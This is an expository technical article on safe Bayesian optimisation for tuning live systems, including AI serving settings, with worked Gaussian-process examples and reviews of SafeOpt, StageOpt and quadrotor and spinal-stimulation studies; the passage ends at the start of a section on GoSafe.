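# Safe Bayesian optimisation for tuning live AI systems with few trials and hard safety limits

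## Tuning a running system with few trials

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a system when only a few tests are practical. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untried settings would do and how far off each prediction could be, and uses both to pick the next test. The idea goes back to the 1960s and is now routine in industry. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that Vizier, Google's optimisation service, has been used on more than 70 million problems. Safe Bayesian optimisation, a branch about ten years old, also requires that no test break a safety limit.

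That demand matters most when the system is already in use. An engineer tuning a prototype can discard a bad test, but customers of a live language-model service experience the poor performance while the test runs.

A configuration is one complete assignment of values to the settings, and a trial means running the system under one configuration and measuring the result. The objective is the quantity to improve, such as requests served per second. A safety constraint is a measured quantity that has to stay on the right side of a stated limit. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, write the problem as

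$$\max_{x \in D} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \ge h_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

where $D$ is the set of configurations on offer, $f$ the objective, each $g_i$ a safety measurement and $h_i$ its limit. Nobody has a formula for $f$ or for any $g_i$. The only way to learn about them is to run a trial at some $x$, which returns the true value plus random error. In the safe version of the problem the inequalities bind at every $x$ tried, and not only at the one finally chosen. Sui and colleagues tested their algorithm on spinal cord stimulation, where a patient feels each trial.

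An upper limit can be turned into a lower limit by changing the sign. If 99% of requests must finish within 500 milliseconds, then $g(x)$ is 500 minus the 99th-percentile delay in milliseconds, and its lower limit is 0.

Trials on a live service are slow as well as risky. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, lists the measurements that operators care about: task-completion rates, safety-incident rates, user satisfaction and retention. These arrive late, and often as a single number for each deployed version. Getting that number can take a large A/B test, in which different groups of users receive different versions. The paper's optimiser gets 30 trials, which is a normal budget in this field. According to Stenger and colleagues, controller tuning typically involves fewer than ten settings and tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning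 would need millions of interactions.

### The settings of a live AI system

| Group | Examples | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Serving parameters | share of GPU memory reserved in advance | continuous |
| | requests per batch; tokens processed per step | integer |
| | compiler optimisation level | categorical, with an order |
| Filter thresholds | the risk score above which a classifier blocks a message | continuous |
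| Routing rules | the difficulty score above which a request goes to a larger model | continuous |
| | which model handles which type of request | categorical |
| Sampling settings | temperature, which controls how random the output is | continuous |
| | how many candidate words the model may draw from | integer |
| System prompt | the standing instructions that precede every conversation | text |

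Tuning parameters one at a time goes badly when the best value of one depends on another, as it does in a language-model server. The server keeps intermediate results for every request in progress in a region of memory called the KV cache. When the cache fills up, the server drops some requests and recomputes them later, which delays them. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the manual page of a widely used open-source server, suggests either reserving a larger share of GPU memory or lowering the number of requests or tokens in a batch. Smaller batches need less memory but do less work in parallel, so the best batch size depends on the memory share. The token limit also affects which users wait. vLLM first schedules requests whose answers are already under way, then fills the rest of the limit with pieces of newly arrived prompts, so changing the limit shifts delay between users waiting for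 an answer to start and users watching one appear.

The list of such settings keeps growing. *AIConfigurator* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, covers settings from the layout of the cluster down to individual engine flags. It avoids trials by using a performance model of the hardware to search the options in about 30 seconds, without running anything on a GPU. The paper reports gains of up to 40% or 50%, depending on the type of model. Where a simulator that good exists, there is much less need for careful live trials. But speed is easier to simulate than how often a new filter threshold blocks harmless questions from real users. For routing, *BOute* (2026) applies Bayesian optimisation with several objectives to serving a mixture of language models on a mixture of GPUs.

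The last column of the table matters because the usual statistical model, the Gaussian process, works best on real numbers. According to Stenger and colleagues, integer and categorical settings need a specially built similarity measure, and choosing the next trial becomes a combinatorial search. Tree-based models handle these settings without modification, but most extensions for constraints and safety rely on Gaussian processes.

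Text is the hardest case because there is no clear way to measure the distance between two paragraphs. Lin and colleagues use a language model to turn prompts into numbers. The model receives the task, the prompts tried so far and their scores. It proposes a few features that seem to matter, such as how strictly a prompt fixes the format of the answer, and rates every prompt on each feature from 0 to 1. Cross-validation picks the set of features that best predicts the scores. Bayesian optimisation then uses the ratings to select a target, and the language model writes a prompt to match it. The method redraws the features after each batch of five trials. On ten benchmark tasks, it did best overall against four other methods that used the same single score per prompt.

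Those tasks measured the offline accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no safety constraint. The result therefore supports the claim that one can search over prompts with 30 trials, but it is little evidence that one can do so safely. The paper's theorem suggests why a safe search would be harder. A prompt that is within $\delta$ of the best according to the ratings is within $\delta + 2BL\eta$ of the truly best, where $\eta$ is the error in the ratings and $B$ and $L$ measure how sharply performance can change. This error leads to a somewhat worse prompt when the ratings measure an objective, but because nobody observes $\eta$, it would make a safety prediction wrong by an unknown amount.

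### Predicting untried configurations

A Gaussian process (GP) gives, for every configuration, a predicted value and a standard deviation. It starts from an assumption about similarity, which the kernel $k(x,x')$ expresses: a number that is high when the results at $x$ and $x'$ ought to be close and falls towards zero as the two configurations move apart. The common squared-exponential kernel, for one setting and a prior variance of 1, is

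$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to move before the result can change much. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, derive the prediction from the rules for conditioning a joint normal distribution. Suppose the trials so far, at $x_1,\dots,x_t$, returned the measurements $y = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of tried configurations, and $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between a new configuration $x$ and each tried one. With a prior mean of zero,

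$$\mu(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k(x)$$

The mean $\mu(x)$ is a weighted sum of past measurements, with more weight on those from similar configurations. The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is the prior variance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the trials. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement error and $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps the model from treating every measurement as exact.

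Consider an example with one setting $x$, between 0 and 1, and a safety margin $g$ that must stay above 0. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance 1, the length-scale 0.2 and the noise variance 0.01. The only trial so far, at $x = 0.5$, returned $g = 1.0$. With a single trial, the matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is the number 1.01.

At $x = 0.55$ the distance from the trial is 0.05, a quarter of a length-scale. The kernel value is $\exp(-0.03125) = 0.969$. The mean is $0.969 \times 1.0 / 1.01 = 0.96$. The variance is $1 - 0.969^2/1.01 = 0.070$, so the standard deviation is 0.26.

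At $x = 0.6$ the distance is half a length-scale and the kernel value is $\exp(-0.125) = 0.882$. The mean drops only to 0.87, but the variance rises to $1 - 0.882^2/1.01 = 0.229$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.48, nearly double its value at $x = 0.55$. By $x = 1$ the model is almost back to its prior, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.00.

The variance formula does not contain $y$. If the trial had returned 0.2 instead of 1.0, the mean at $x = 0.6$ would be 0.17 and the standard deviation would still be 0.48. So a GP with fixed assumptions is no more uncertain after a surprising measurement than after an expected one, and it relies on the kernel being right.

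How much rides on that is easy to compute. Under the length-scale of 0.2, the chance that $g$ is below 0 at $x = 0.6$ is 3.4%. With a length-scale of 0.1 the mean there would be 0.60, the standard deviation 0.80 and the chance 23%. With 0.4 the chance would be about one in 7,000. The measurement is the same in all three cases, and it cannot help to choose between them. The usual way to pick a length-scale is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability that the model gives to the data:

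$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| - \tfrac{t}{2}\log 2\pi$$

After one trial, $K$ is 1 for any length-scale $\ell$, so this number does not depend on $\ell$. A few more trials help, but Stenger and colleagues warn that the estimates are often poor early in a run. They recommend adding a prior that keeps the length-scale and the noise within sensible ranges. Many studies of safe optimisation instead fix the values beforehand, although according to the review it is not always clear how to choose them for a system whose behaviour is unknown.

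### Choosing the next trial

Each round of Bayesian optimisation fits the GP to all trials so far, scores every untried configuration with an acquisition function, runs a trial at the configuration with the top score, and adds the result to the data. For a problem with $d$ settings and no safety limits, Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with about $d + 4$ trials spread over the range. When the budget runs out, they advise choosing the tried configuration with the best predicted mean, not the one with the best single measurement, which may be due to luck.

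An acquisition function has to weigh two reasons for running a trial: the result looks likely to be good, or the model knows little about that region. The upper confidence bound does this by adding them,

$$\text{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

so that a configuration gets credit for the best it might plausibly deliver. A large $\beta$ favours exploration. Theory offers values of $\beta$ that guarantee convergence, but they tend to explore too much in practice, and most people set it to a constant.

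Expected improvement asks by how much, on average, a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If $f^+$ is the best value so far and $z = (\mu(x) - f^+)/\sigma(x)$, then

$$\text{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The first part rewards a high mean, the second a wide spread. There is no $\beta$ to set. The formula does assume that $f^+$ is known exactly, which is false when measurements are noisy; Stenger and colleagues advise against the plain version in that case, while noting that people use it widely anyway.

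In the example, suppose the objective $f$ has the same prior as the safety margin $g$ and its measurement at $x = 0.5$ was also 1.0. The upper confidence bound with $\beta = 2$ is highest near $x = 0.75$, and expected improvement is highest near $x = 0.68$. (By symmetry, 0.25 and 0.32 score equally well.) Under the model of $g$, the chance of breaking the safety limit is 31% at $x = 0.75$ and 19% at $x = 0.68$. Neither acquisition function accounts for this risk, because neither includes $g$.

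### Four kinds of constrained problem

"Optimisation with constraints" covers at least four different problems. Stenger and colleagues criticise earlier reviews for overlooking or conflating them.

Some constraints can be checked without running a trial. For example, the memory share cannot exceed 1, a system prompt has to fit the model's input limit, and a company may insist that a certain sentence stays in the prompt. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call these a priori constraints, to distinguish them from those that only a run can verify. The review recommends leaving configurations that violate them out of $D$. It helps to move as many limits as possible into this class, because checking them uses no trials and involves no statistical error.

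In constrained Bayesian optimisation, the final answer must satisfy a limit that depends on a quantity only trials reveal. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller tuned to save energy. Without a limit on tracking error, the best configuration switches everything off. A filter tuned only to let nothing harmful through would likewise block every message. The standard method fits a second GP to the constraint and multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the constraint holds. Trials may break the limit freely and still count as information.

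Optimisation with a limited budget of failures falls between that and full safety. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, consider an industrial drill, where snapping a few drill bits is acceptable in order to learn to drill faster. Their method allows at most a fixed number of failures. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, budget the severity of violations instead of the number. They tune cooling equipment that can run slightly too hot for a short while but not far too hot. The user assigns a penalty to each size of violation, and every trial must, with high probability, use no more than a chosen fraction of the remaining budget. The method reduces to ordinary constrained optimisation when the budget is infinite and comes close to safe optimisation when it is zero.

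Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to satisfy every safety constraint, usually with a stated probability. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) explain that it differs from constrained Bayesian optimisation mainly in when the limit has to hold. Most safe methods use the pessimistic confidence bound, so a configuration qualifies only if $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ for the safety measurement is above the limit.

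The example shows how much these attitudes differ. Each row below gives the next trial under a different rule, starting from the same single measurement. The third and fourth rows use expected improvement multiplied by the probability that $g$ is above 0. The fourth also requires the model's prediction for $g$, minus two standard deviations, to be no more than 0.2 below the limit.

| Rule | Next trial at $x$ | Chance that $g$ is below 0 |
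|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, limit ignored | 0.75 | 31% |
| Expected improvement, limit ignored | 0.68 | 19% |
| Constrained: improvement times probability of meeting the limit | 0.63 | 10% |
| Budgeted: the same, with a shortfall of at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Safe: expected improvement where $\mu - 2\sigma$ of $g$ is above 0 | 0.59 | 2% |

The constrained rule discounts risky configurations, but it will still choose one with a one-in-ten chance of a violation if the possible gain is large enough. Someone who takes "constrained" to mean "safe" and runs such a method on live traffic will see violations they did not expect. A zero-failure method, on the other hand, can be too cautious. Marco and colleagues observe that it ignores any budget of failures the user was willing to allow, and so misses good regions that lie beyond an unsafe gap.

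Older vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint relaxable if the system still returns meaningful measurements when the constraint fails, and they say that a search need satisfy relaxable constraints only at its final answer. This usage is alive in the current literature: *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026) takes it over, and uses configurations that break the limits to guide the search. A delay limit on a live service is relaxable in this sense, since a server that answers too slowly still reports its delay perfectly well. Yet the users wait all the same. Whether a violation spoils the data and whether it hurts somebody are separate questions, and a hard constraint in the safety sense concerns the second. (A crash can do both, because it may leave no measurement behind at all.)

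Papers also differ on what it means to satisfy the limit. Sui and colleagues apply the limit to the true value $g(x)$, while Stenger and colleagues formulate the safe problem with the limit on the noisy measurement. The difference is tiny in the example, where allowing for noise raises the standard deviation at $x = 0.6$ from 0.48 to 0.49. It could be large on a live service that measures each configuration for an hour. Measurement noise may then make a trial pass when the true delay is over the limit, or fail when it is under.

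A per-trial probability is also weaker than it sounds. The 2% in the last row is more exactly 2.3%, the chance that a normal variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. Xu and colleagues prove that if each trial $t$ stays within what it may spend with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_t$, then a whole run of $T$ trials stays within budget with probability at least

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \epsilon_t)$$

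For 30 trials with a 2.3% risk of violation each, the product of the probabilities of staying safe is about one half. Reducing the risk for the whole run to 5% requires a risk of roughly 0.17% per trial, or a margin of 2.9 standard deviations instead of 2. These figures assume that the GP's probabilities are right, and those probabilities depend on a length-scale that someone has to choose.

Safe optimisation needs a safe starting point, which the other kinds do not. Before any trial, the model in the example predicts $g$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, so each configuration has an even chance of breaking the limit and none qualifies as safe. Sui and colleagues therefore assume an initial safe set, containing at least one configuration already known to be safe. For a live system, the obvious candidate is its current configuration, provided that somebody has checked it against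 the same limits. A safe method can then only work outwards through configurations that it can certify as safe. If an unsafe region separates the best configuration from the initial safe set, the search may never reach it, so Sui and colleagues define success as finding the best configuration that is safely reachable from the start.

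## Quadrotor controllers: growing a set of safe settings

A quadrotor is a small drone with four rotors. To hold a position, its controller measures how far the drone has drifted and how fast it is moving, then tilts the drone to bring it back. A few numbers, called gains, determine how sharply it tilts. Poor gains make the drone sluggish or cause it to oscillate or crash. Engineers usually adjust the gains by hand, one flight at a time, starting from values that keep the drone in the air but make it fly badly.

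SafeOpt automates this cautious routine. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems in which a single measurement is both the objective to maximise and the safety constraint, since it must never fall below a limit $h$. The algorithm tries only configurations it can already certify as safe, and uses each result to certify a few more.

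### One round of SafeOpt

1. Start from the initial safe set $S_0$.
2. Fit the GP to all trials so far. For each configuration, compute a lower confidence bound $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper one, $u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$.
3. Admit configurations to the safe set $S$ if the lower bounds show that they clear the limit.
4. Within $S$, mark the possible maximisers. These are the configurations whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in $S$. If the bounds are right, none of the others can be the best.
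5. Also within $S$, mark the possible expanders, where a good result would bring at least one new configuration into the safe set.
6. Run a trial at whichever marked configuration has the widest confidence interval, and return to step 2.

Trying a mediocre configuration can be worthwhile because the result may show that better configurations are safe. An ordinary acquisition function restricted to the safe set doesn't account for this benefit. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with one such rule, Safe-UCB, which picks the safe configuration with the highest upper bound. They tested both on 100 random functions of two settings, searching each function from 100 different safe starting points. Safe-UCB did worse on average because it sometimes failed to try low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

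The example from the previous section shows how the set grows. There the safety margin $g$ had to stay above 0, and the only trial, at $x = 0.5$, returned 1.0. Suppose that the operator also wants a higher $g$, that $\beta = 2$, and that the available configurations are 0.05 apart. The table gives the lower bound after that trial and after a second, at $x = 0.55$, which returned 0.9.

| $x$ | Lower bound after one trial | Lower bound after two trials |
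|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.65 | −0.57 | −0.07 |

After one trial, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 are safe. All three are possible maximisers, since their upper bounds exceed 0.79, and the two outer ones tie for the widest interval. SafeOpt therefore tries one of those two, say 0.55. The result lowers the predicted mean at $x = 0.6$ from 0.87 to 0.78 and the standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.20. Because the standard deviation falls by much more than the mean, 0.6 becomes safe. Had the trial returned 0.2 instead, the mean at 0.6 would be −0.29 and 0.6 would stay outside the safe set.

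The safe set also grows on the left, where nobody has run a trial. The squared-exponential kernel assumes very smooth functions, so the model can estimate a slope from two neighbouring measurements and extrapolate it to $x = 0.4$. The next trial goes there because 0.4 now has the widest interval in the safe set. This extrapolation is reliable only if the real system is as smooth as the kernel assumes.

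### Lipschitz constants and GP bounds

The original algorithm does not use the GP in quite this way to admit new configurations. It uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, the greatest rate at which the function can change per unit of change in the settings. If a safe configuration $x$ has a lower bound well above the limit, then everything close enough to $x$ must be safe too:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' \in D \;:\; \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h \,\}$$

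Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two configurations. The GP supplies the bound at $x$, and $L$ carries it over to $x'$.

In the example, the lower bound at $x = 0.5$ after one trial is 0.79. With $L = 10$, the safe set extends 0.079 to either side, so it includes 0.45 and 0.55 but not 0.4 or 0.6, as before. With $L = 16$, the set does not grow. With $L = 5$, it extends to 0.65, where $g$ has a 13% chance of being below 0 under the GP. Guessing $L$ too high can therefore keep the safe set from growing, while guessing too low can lead to unsafe trials.

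The first quadrotor study, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015), dropped the constant for this reason. It counted a configuration as safe when that configuration's own GP lower bound cleared the limit, as in the table. To find expanders, its algorithm treats the upper bound at $x$ as if it were a trial result, refits the GP and counts the configurations that would become safe. At $x = 0.55$ the upper bound is 1.49. Adding that result would raise the lower bound at 0.6 from −0.08 to 1.56, so 0.55 is an expander.

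This version has one fewer parameter but a weaker theoretical guarantee. A year later, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) proved in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that GP bounds alone keep every trial safe with the same probability as before. They could not prove that the search will explore everything it could safely reach, because that part of the original proof relies on $L$ to determine how far each measurement extends the safe set.

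The original algorithm also intersects each confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so a configuration that has entered the safe set never leaves it. The GP-only version recomputes the bounds from scratch each time, so a bad result can shrink the safe set, which is arguably better on a real system.

### What the theorem guarantees

The 2015 theorem makes four assumptions:

- The initial safe set is not empty, and everything in it meets the limit.
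- The function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$.
- Its squared RKHS norm is at most a known number $B$. The RKHS norm (for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space") measures how irregular a function is under the chosen kernel.
- The measurement error averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and it never exceeds a known bound $\sigma$.

The user picks a failure probability $\delta$ and a precision $\epsilon$. The multiplier $\beta$ then has to change with the number of trials $t$:

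$$\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the function. (The paper itself uses the symbol $\beta_t$ for the square.) With probability at least $1 - \delta$, two things are then true together. Every trial satisfies $f(x_t) \ge h$, and from some trial $t^*$ onwards the configuration with the best lower bound is within $\epsilon$ of the reachable optimum. The probability covers the whole run, however long it lasts, unlike the per-trial risk of 2.3% that comes with a fixed $\beta$ of 2.

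"Reachable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that someone knew $f$ to within $\epsilon$ everywhere in a set $S$. The Lipschitz constant would then let them add

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, x \in D : \text{some } x' \in S \text{ has } f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \,\}$$

Repeating this step from $S_0$ until it adds nothing new gives the set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, and the reachable optimum is the highest value of $f$ in that set. No algorithm that relies only on $L$ and on measurements of precision $\epsilon$ could certify anything outside it. If the true margin at $x = 0.55$ is 0.9, with $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step from there covers everything up to $x = 0.63$. Because a smaller margin gives a smaller step, a stretch of barely safe configurations can stop the expansion before it reaches the best one.

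The number of trials $t^*$ is the smallest integer that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of configurations reachable with perfect measurements. For the running example, with ten reachable configurations, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to more than a hundred trillion trials. The optimality half of the theorem is a statement about the long run. It gives no help in planning a budget of 30.

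The safety half has a similar problem, because the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 260 after a single trial. With an interval that wide, the lower bound at $x = 0.5$, the configuration just tried, is −25. The search would be safe but useless, because it would stay inside the initial safe set for a very long time.

The 2016 proof draws on a tighter result from the theory of bandit problems. Now taking $B$ as a bound on the norm itself, for a single measured function it has

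$$\beta_t = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

After one trial in the example, $\beta$ is $B + 1.0$. A function that equals 1 at some point has a norm of at least 1 under this kernel, so the $\beta$ of 2 in the table is the smallest value that the theorem could justify. If $B$ were 5, $\beta$ would be 6, and $x = 0.55$ would have a lower bound of −0.63 and stay out of the safe set. The result therefore depends heavily on $B$, and later work on pendulum and car controllers examined whether $B$ can be known in practice. The quadrotor experiments used a $\beta$ of 2 throughout without trying to determine $B$. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, this roughly limits the risk of each trial instead of the risk of the whole run.

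### Film ratings and spinal-cord recordings

Sui and colleagues tested the 2015 algorithm on two sets of recorded data. One was MovieLens-100k, which holds 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used one group of users to learn 20 numbers describing each film, along with the typical spread of tastes, which gave them a GP for a new user's ratings. In each trial, the algorithm recommended a film and received the user's real rating from the data, so it could only recommend films the user had rated. The safety limit was the average of all ratings, and each run lasted 300 recommendations.

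For one user, the initial safe set was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the limit. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound search began with *Star Wars* and *Men in Black*, and had broken the limit by its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Across all users, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. The test provides little evidence about optimisation, because with only five possible ratings every algorithm found a top-rated film quickly.

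The other data came from rats with spinal-cord injuries. Electrodes on the spine stimulated the nerves, and the researchers recorded leg muscle activity. Each configuration was four numbers giving the positions of the positive and negative electrodes. The muscle response had to stay above a limit, since bad configurations set back recovery and were often painful. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while the ordinary search tried configurations that fell below the limit early on.

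In this test the kernel came from 351 recorded stimulations of 126 configurations, so the search began with a measure of similarity learned from earlier trials, some of them presumably bad. The film test had a comparable advantage in the ratings of earlier users. Operators with years of logs from similar systems may have the same advantage, but it isn't available for a new system.

### Thirty flights, and a crash

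Berkenkamp and colleagues had no such data. They used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a consumer quadrotor, and asked it to move one metre sideways and stop. At each moment their controller sent a desired tilt

$$u = k_1 (x - r) + k_2 \dot x$$

to the drone's on-board software, where $x$ is the position, $r$ the target and $\dot x$ the speed. The on-board software was proprietary, so they could not calculate the best gains from a model of the drone. Each trial was a five-second flight, which they scored by combining the position error, the motion of the drone and the control effort.

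The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ could each take 100 values between −0.6 and 0.1, which makes 10,000 configurations. The range deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to cause a crash. The search started from $(-0.4, -0.4)$, which made the quadrotor fly poorly but kept it stable. The safety limit ruled out any pair that performed significantly worse than this one. The limit had to be below the starting pair's performance, because otherwise no neighbour would qualify as safe. Likewise, if the safety limit for a live service is set at its current performance, a safe search has no new settings to try.

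The researchers set the length-scale by hand, at 0.05 for both gains, and chose a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. They did not re-estimate the length-scale during the run, because confidence bounds may no longer contain the true function when the length-scale is estimated from data the algorithm chose itself.

In 30 flights, no pair of gains performed below the limit. The first three flights tested gains near the starting point, the next ones spread out over the growing safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best pair, which gave a fast and smooth movement. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun at $(0.1, 0.1)$, where the model was least certain and the controller is unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe this work as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot, and Stenger and colleagues credit it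 with introducing the idea to control and robotics. Their 2026 review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation of any kind to tune parameters on real hardware. It treats safe search as an extension, alongside constraints, multiple objectives and changing conditions.

Thirty flights without a failure are encouraging but do not establish a low failure rate. If the flights were independent and equally risky, this result would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% per flight.

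In the follow-up study, the drone had a different controller, with a time constant and a damping ratio to tune, and the objective was the average distance from the target. At first the only safety constraint was again a minimum on the objective. The algorithm moved towards ever shorter time constants, which improved the score but also made the drone more aggressive and amplified measurement noise. The researchers stopped the experiment after one serious crash. Limiting the objective didn't keep the drone safe, because a configuration could score well and still be dangerous.

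Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints, each with its own GP. A configuration enters the safe set only if it satisfies every limit. The next trial tests the marked configuration with the widest interval for any objective or constraint function. For the quadrotor, the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the rate of rotation, since fast rotation is a sign that the drone is oscillating. With this limit, the search moved to higher damping ratios and stopped before reaching the dangerous region.

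No theorem could have prevented that crash, because the guarantee covers only the quantities people choose to measure and the limits they set. The rotation limit came from an engineer who knew what an unstable drone looks like. A chatbot operator who limits only the rate of user complaints is in the same position as the researchers were before they added the rotation limit.

The study also showed how to carry results over to new conditions. The drone flew circles with a radius of one metre, and the researchers treated its speed as a context, a variable that affects the results but isn't chosen by the optimiser. A second kernel measured how similar two speeds are. The search started with flights at 1 metre per second and reached 1.8 without breaking a limit. Faster circles needed gentler control. The proof requires at least one known safe configuration for every context that arises. The researchers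 could ensure this by choosing the speed themselves, but nobody chooses the traffic on a public service, so the algorithm may have no configuration it can certify as safe when an unfamiliar load arrives.

### Spending fewer trials on exploration

A common complaint about SafeOpt is that it wastes trials by testing wherever uncertainty is greatest, even when the result would matter little. Having several functions adds another problem, because SafeOpt compares the widths of their confidence intervals directly. If throughput varies by hundreds and the error rate by hundredths, the widest interval nearly always belongs to throughput, which delays learning about safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues recognised this and suggested rescaling each function by its prior spread.

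In 2018 Sui and colleagues proposed StageOpt, which separates expanding the safe set from optimising within it. It first tries only expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. When the safe set stops growing, it switches to an ordinary upper-confidence-bound search inside the set. The safety proof still applies, and the algorithm never has to compare the widths of the objective's and constraint's confidence intervals.

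The tests of StageOpt used random functions of two settings, with safety functions that varied a tenth as much as the objective. There were 30 combinations of functions, ten safe starting points for each, and 100 trials per run. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good configurations sooner, except in the easiest case, with one safety function, where they performed about equally. To meet the same overall risk limit of 10%, constrained expected improvement had to keep its risk to 0.1% per trial, and with that limit it failed to find the optimum.

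The same paper reports the use of StageOpt in 564 trials of spinal stimulation over ten weeks, which aimed to restore grip in a patient with paralysis of all four limbs. StageOpt chose the stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode using comparisons between patterns instead of scores. It tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its patterns were better than the physicians' best pattern.

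This is strong evidence for safety by the standards of the field, although it comes from a single patient with no comparison group. However, the physicians judged the safe set complete only after 300 to 400 trials, and in the simulations the expansion stage could take up to 80 of 100 trials. An operator with 30 trials who follows StageOpt literally could use all of them to map what is safe before starting to improve the service.

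Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, trace the waste to the use of uncertainty as a stand-in for what the search needs to know, namely which untried configurations are safe. Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if configuration $z$ is safe and 0 if not. The entropy $H[\Psi(z)]$ measures how unsure the model is about this yes-or-no question. It is highest, at 0.69, when the chance is even. The method runs the next trial at the safe configuration $x$ that promises the largest reduction in entropy for some $z$:

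$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_t}\ \max_{z}\ \Big( H_t[\Psi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H_{t+1}[\Psi(z) \mid x, y] \Big)$$

The expectation averages over the results $y$ that a trial at $x$ might return. A short formula approximates it, so no simulation is needed.

After one trial in the running example, the candidates are again 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. A trial at 0.55 would give little information about $z = 1$, which is too far away, and only a moderate amount about $z = 0.6$, which is already probably safe. It would give the most information about $z = 0.7$, where it should reduce the entropy from 0.53 to 0.35. The method therefore picks 0.55 (or its mirror image, 0.45), as SafeOpt does. The two methods are more likely to choose differently when some configurations give noisier measurements than others, because a noisy configuration can remain highly uncertain even when another trial there would give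 very little information.

The approach needs no Lipschitz constant and no grid of configurations, but its convergence theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level, but there is no proof that the set will include every configuration it could have reached. The rule only explores, so finding the best configuration within the safe set takes a separate step.

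### Crossing an unsafe gap

None of these changes gets the search past an unsafe region between the current configuration and a better one. Such regions occur even in simple control systems.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that SafeOpt determines whether a configuration was safe only after the trial ends. But a physical failure takes time to develop, and a robot that is about to fall over can still recover if another controller takes over soon enough. GoSafe therefore tries configurations that it has not certified as safe, and switches to a backup controller when a trial starts to go wrong.

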